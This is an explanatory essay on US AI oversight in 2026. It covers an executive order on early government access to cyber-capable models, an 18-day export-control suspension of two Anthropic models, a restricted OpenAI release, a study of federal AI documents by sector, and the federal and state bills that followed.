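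A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that definition. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may work with officials to choose those partners. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

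The early-access scheme covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a virus more contagious would be covered only if it was also good at hacking. Wang and colleagues generally oppose rules on models but make an exception for biological weapons, so the order omits the danger on which supporters and opponents of such rules come closest to agreeing.

Section 3 also bars using the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from NYU Stern's human rights centre, interprets this as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", roughly what Tutt had proposed. It adds that a compulsory system would need a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous, and the order starts to build such a test.

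The president could not have gone much further alone. An article on the law and policy website Just Security argued that compulsory permits would need an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt without one. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted under an existing statute.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, who could use it to defend computer systems.

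According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two of its models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

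The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do the same things, and that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It still trained an additional filter, even though the filter blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Access returned the next day. Anthropic meanwhile promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

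Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in playing down the danger. The company also reported that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong. The government did not publish or explain the directive at the time, so outsiders had no official account to compare with Anthropic's.

The most likely legal basis for the directive was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chip-making equipment bound for particular buyers in China. It had never before used one to cut off all foreigners from a product.

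According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export rules were a strained fit. The rules restrict "releasing" technology to foreigners, but a chatbot's future answers do not exist yet, and Commerce's own export bureau had said that potential access is not release. Commerce might instead have used a control category written for model weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created one.

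The FDA similarly stretched animal drug law to cover genetically engineered salmon, and a judge accepted its reading. The Commerce Department lifted its controls after 18 days, leaving courts little time to consider whether a chatbot can be an export.

### A request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked it to do so on security grounds, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

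OpenAI agreed and told the government which partners were taking part. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected to making such a process "the long-term default", saying this kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had cleared a wider launch in early July and that OpenAI had scheduled it for 9 July, so the public waited 13 days.

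### Whether this amounts to licensing

By midsummer five federal bodies had a role in overseeing frontier models, and none of them was an AI regulator.

| Federal body | Role | Source of its power |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Decides which models count as covered | The June order |
| Treasury Department | Leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | The June order |
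| Commerce Department | Cut off foreign nationals, and in effect everyone, from two models | Export control law |
| Two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science policy | Requested a smaller first launch of GPT-5.6 | None, because this was a request |

The division of work did not always follow expertise. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, questioned why Treasury should lead the clearinghouse while the offices with much of the government's cybersecurity knowledge were only consulted. Treasury knows banks, which are an obvious target for hackers, but it is a sector agency leading on a problem that affects every sector.

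Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. He made the argument in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal website Lawfare. He argues that no single step created the system, but that together the steps let the administration decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Officials did not need to threaten OpenAI, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

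Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In his letter of 30 June, he told the company that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had therefore needed a licence, in the ordinary legal sense, for 18 days. OpenAI called its limited preview the strongest path to wider availability, which suggests that it also needed permission.

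Conner's political opponents have reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, says that Trump's order works as involuntary preapproval. Its writer had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and by late June considered the prediction correct.

The official position is that the framework is voluntary and that the order itself rules out licensing. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, from the law and economics centre ICLE, quotes a scholar who called the order "a meaningful improvement" over plans to turn frontier AI into a licensed industry. Defenders can add that a 13-day delay is short compared with those for drugs or drones, and that publishing the tests for hacking ability could help adversaries.

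Conner accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. He objects that this one acted in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a "supply chain risk" in February. He also imagines officials choosing one political party as a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other. Nothing in the published order would prevent this.

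The term "licensing system" slightly overstates what happened in June and July. It is based on two cases within a month, and only one involved a legal command. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no law until Commerce sends it a letter. But the arrangement is worse for developers than licensing in one respect. An FDA applicant can read the criteria and dispute the reasons given for a refusal, whereas Anthropic first learned of the standard for its model when it received the directive.

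The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's open questions included which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on companies voluntarily handing over models before release. In early November, the administration was still withholding information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

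Officials can keep the tests secret and still be open about the process. Tech Policy Press suggested that they keep the benchmarks classified but publish a simple threshold of computation or capability, so that developers would know whether the government would review their models. The threshold would have the faults that Wang and colleagues describe, but it would only decide which models get reviewed, and a mistake there would do less harm than a mistake about what a developer may release.

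### What 684 federal documents cover

The March recommendations assume that existing agencies are dealing with AI in their own fields. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), from MIT and other institutions, tried to measure how much attention each field gets. They used 684 federal documents about AI, including bills, laws and executive orders, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

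The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each document for how fully it covered 14 sectors and 24 kinds of risk. A brief mention counted as minimal coverage. Good coverage of a sector required a clear description of rules or controls, typically several sentences long. The researchers then compared the scores with ratings from 272 experts, who had judged how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

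| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of those with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 (61%) | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 (57%) | 69% |
| Education | 220 (32%) | 24% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 (25%) | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 (14%) | 39% |

Finance stands out because the experts' median rating of its vulnerability was 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. One of those was fraud and scams, yet only a fifth of the documents that discussed fraud also mentioned finance.

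To compare ratings with attention, Hung and colleagues convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. For finance and fraud, the rating becomes (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1, the share is 0.2, and the gap is 0.8. They then square a sector's 24 gaps, average the squares and take the square root, which gives extra weight to large gaps. A sector with a gap of 0.5 on every risk scores 0.50, while one with the same average gap, but 0.2 on half the risks and 0.8 on the rest, scores 0.58. Finance had the widest combined gap. When the researchers also allowed for how detailed the coverage was, finance and health care had the two widest.

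The researchers rightly warn against treating these gaps as proof of weak regulation. Like Schwab and colleagues' count, the collection mostly leaves out general laws that never mention AI, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A field with strong old laws may need few new documents, so a sector system that worked perfectly could look neglected by this measure.

The count also gives a failed bill the same weight as an enacted law, and a clause about a training programme the same weight as a major executive order. Most gaps would be positive anyway, because experts rate nearly every sector as fairly vulnerable and no sector appears in every document. The wider project compared several AI models with human reviewers on only six documents before using one to score the whole collection. The figure for public administration may be high because Congress and the president find it easier to instruct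 their own agencies than to regulate private companies.

Limited attention is more worrying for risks that older statutes weren't written to address. Only nine of the 684 documents mention the dangers of many AI agents interacting, and only one covers them well. Thirty-eight discuss AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and ten of those cover the topic well. These risks come from the model rather than from banking or medicine, so a lending law or a medical device law is unlikely to already cover them. Hung and colleagues found that risks fitting an established regulatory category, such as privacy, tended to get wider attention.

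### Who would regulate whom under the plans in Congress

Members of both chambers of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The main plans differ most on who would have power over model developers.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June, two days after the president's order. Large developers would have to deal with "catastrophic" risks and disclose them, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange, states could not make or enforce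 laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years.

Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described the draft as writing existing federal programmes into law. The draft therefore avoids a new regulator, as the White House wants, while still giving developers federal duties. Its best feature is probably the three-year limit on preempting state laws, because if the federal rules disappoint, the states get their powers back without having to win a vote.

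House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of them had co-written it, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. An auditor who came every six months could also miss a whole model. Hung and colleagues note that OpenAI launched GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 less than 100 days apart. Much would also depend on who chose and paid the auditors, given how leniently the Office of Thrift Supervision treated Washington Mutual.

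By September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger measure. Their draft would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, known as a duty of care, and would also let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would override state AI laws as well.

A statutory power to block models would give a proper legal basis to what Commerce did to Anthropic in June. Conner wants Congress to consider one, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional veto. Anthropic made a similar request on the day it lost its models, calling for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The request was partly self-interested, since a statute would also bind its competitors, but it is hard to fault. The best objection is Rosen's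 point that fear of blame makes regulators too cautious, so an official with the power to block models would probably block too many.

Smaller bills deal with parts of the same problem. Conner regards the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to govern restrictions on models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident, so Congress would at least have the information it lacked in June.

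Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. No other main plan would create a new body for the purpose. A serious argument for the plan is that if the worst dangers arise inside a developer's laboratory, a hospital regulator will never see them and a 30-day review before release will come too late.

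The bill's weak point is its list of precursor traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason in November, argued that the ban would cover systems people already use. That month, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

| Plan | Who would act | On whom | Stage reached |
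|---|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March | Existing agencies | Companies using AI in each agency's field | Advice to Congress |
| Executive order, June | The NSA and other federal bodies | Developers that volunteer | In effect, but the framework is unpublished |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Auditors and existing federal programmes | The largest developers | Draft |
| Senate draft, September | The federal government, with power to block | AI companies | Draft under negotiation |
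| Sanders–Casar bill, September | A new department | Developers of advanced AI | Introduced |

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026.

### State laws on frontier developers

California and New York passed their own laws while Congress was still debating. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires all developers of these models to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

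California and New York both relied on existing agencies. In California, AI incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles wildfires and earthquakes. New York put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the successor to the state's old banking department.

Supporters of preemption can argue that two states have already set different deadlines for reporting the same kind of incident, that other states could add more, and that reconciling the rules would take effort that developers could put into safety. Supporters of the state laws can answer that a company able to train a frontier model can manage two reporting deadlines, and that the states' rules are modest. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, as the federal government in effect did in June.

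The administration has tried to remove such laws without Congress. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* notes that a December 2025 executive order sought to supersede state rules the administration considered restrictive. But an executive order alone cannot displace a state statute. When a federal court struck down Newton's drone ordinance, the FAA already had rules for the same flights. No federal agency has comparable rules for the development of AI models, so Justice Department lawyers who challenge California's law will have much less conflicting federal law to cite.
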